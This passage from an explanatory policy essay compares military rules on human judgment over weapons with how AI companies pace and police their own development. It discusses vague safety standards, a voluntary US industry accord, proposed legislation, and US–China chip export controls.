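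Vague wording is a second shared weakness. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Anthropic's is a "strong argument" that risk is contained. In both cases, the organisation bound by the standard is the first to judge whether it has met it. Anthropic concedes that another company might have a very different idea of good risk assessment. Precise thresholds are also hard to set. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and said that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

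Schelling's reasoning favours a line that rivals can recognise without haggling. A ban on AI building its successor without human oversight comes closer to such a line than any particular value of perplexity, and Kaplan and Amodei both want to prevent AI from doing this. But AI already does part of the work of building new models, so the ban would have to draw a line within a process already under way, whereas governments can still rule out letting machines make launch decisions in advance of it happening.

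### Where the comparison misleads

A company developing AI on its own computers faces nothing like jamming or fast missiles, the best military reasons for skipping human approval. It can usually stop a training run, look at the results and start again. Doing so takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on whether the first to finish gains a decisive advantage. Bauschard asks how a small lead on one model would turn into military domination, given the importance of manufacturing, energy and alliances. If it would not, a company or country could accept finishing a few months later, and the case against restraint would be weaker than it is for an army under fire.

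Companies are also subject to governments, so competitors in one country can ask for a law that slows all of them. Amodei now proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits, and Anthropic states in its policy that outside bodies should judge all the leading developers.

So far the United States has chosen something softer. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the pace to the firms. He agrees with Amodei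 that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it would also profit if its rivals did.

A national law would not end the race between the United States and China, where the experience with weapons is more relevant. Amodei wants the two governments to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions may preserve an American lead that could give the United States time to be cautious. They may also convince Beijing that the United States intends to use its lead against China, a fear that Patell and Guest want Washington to calm.
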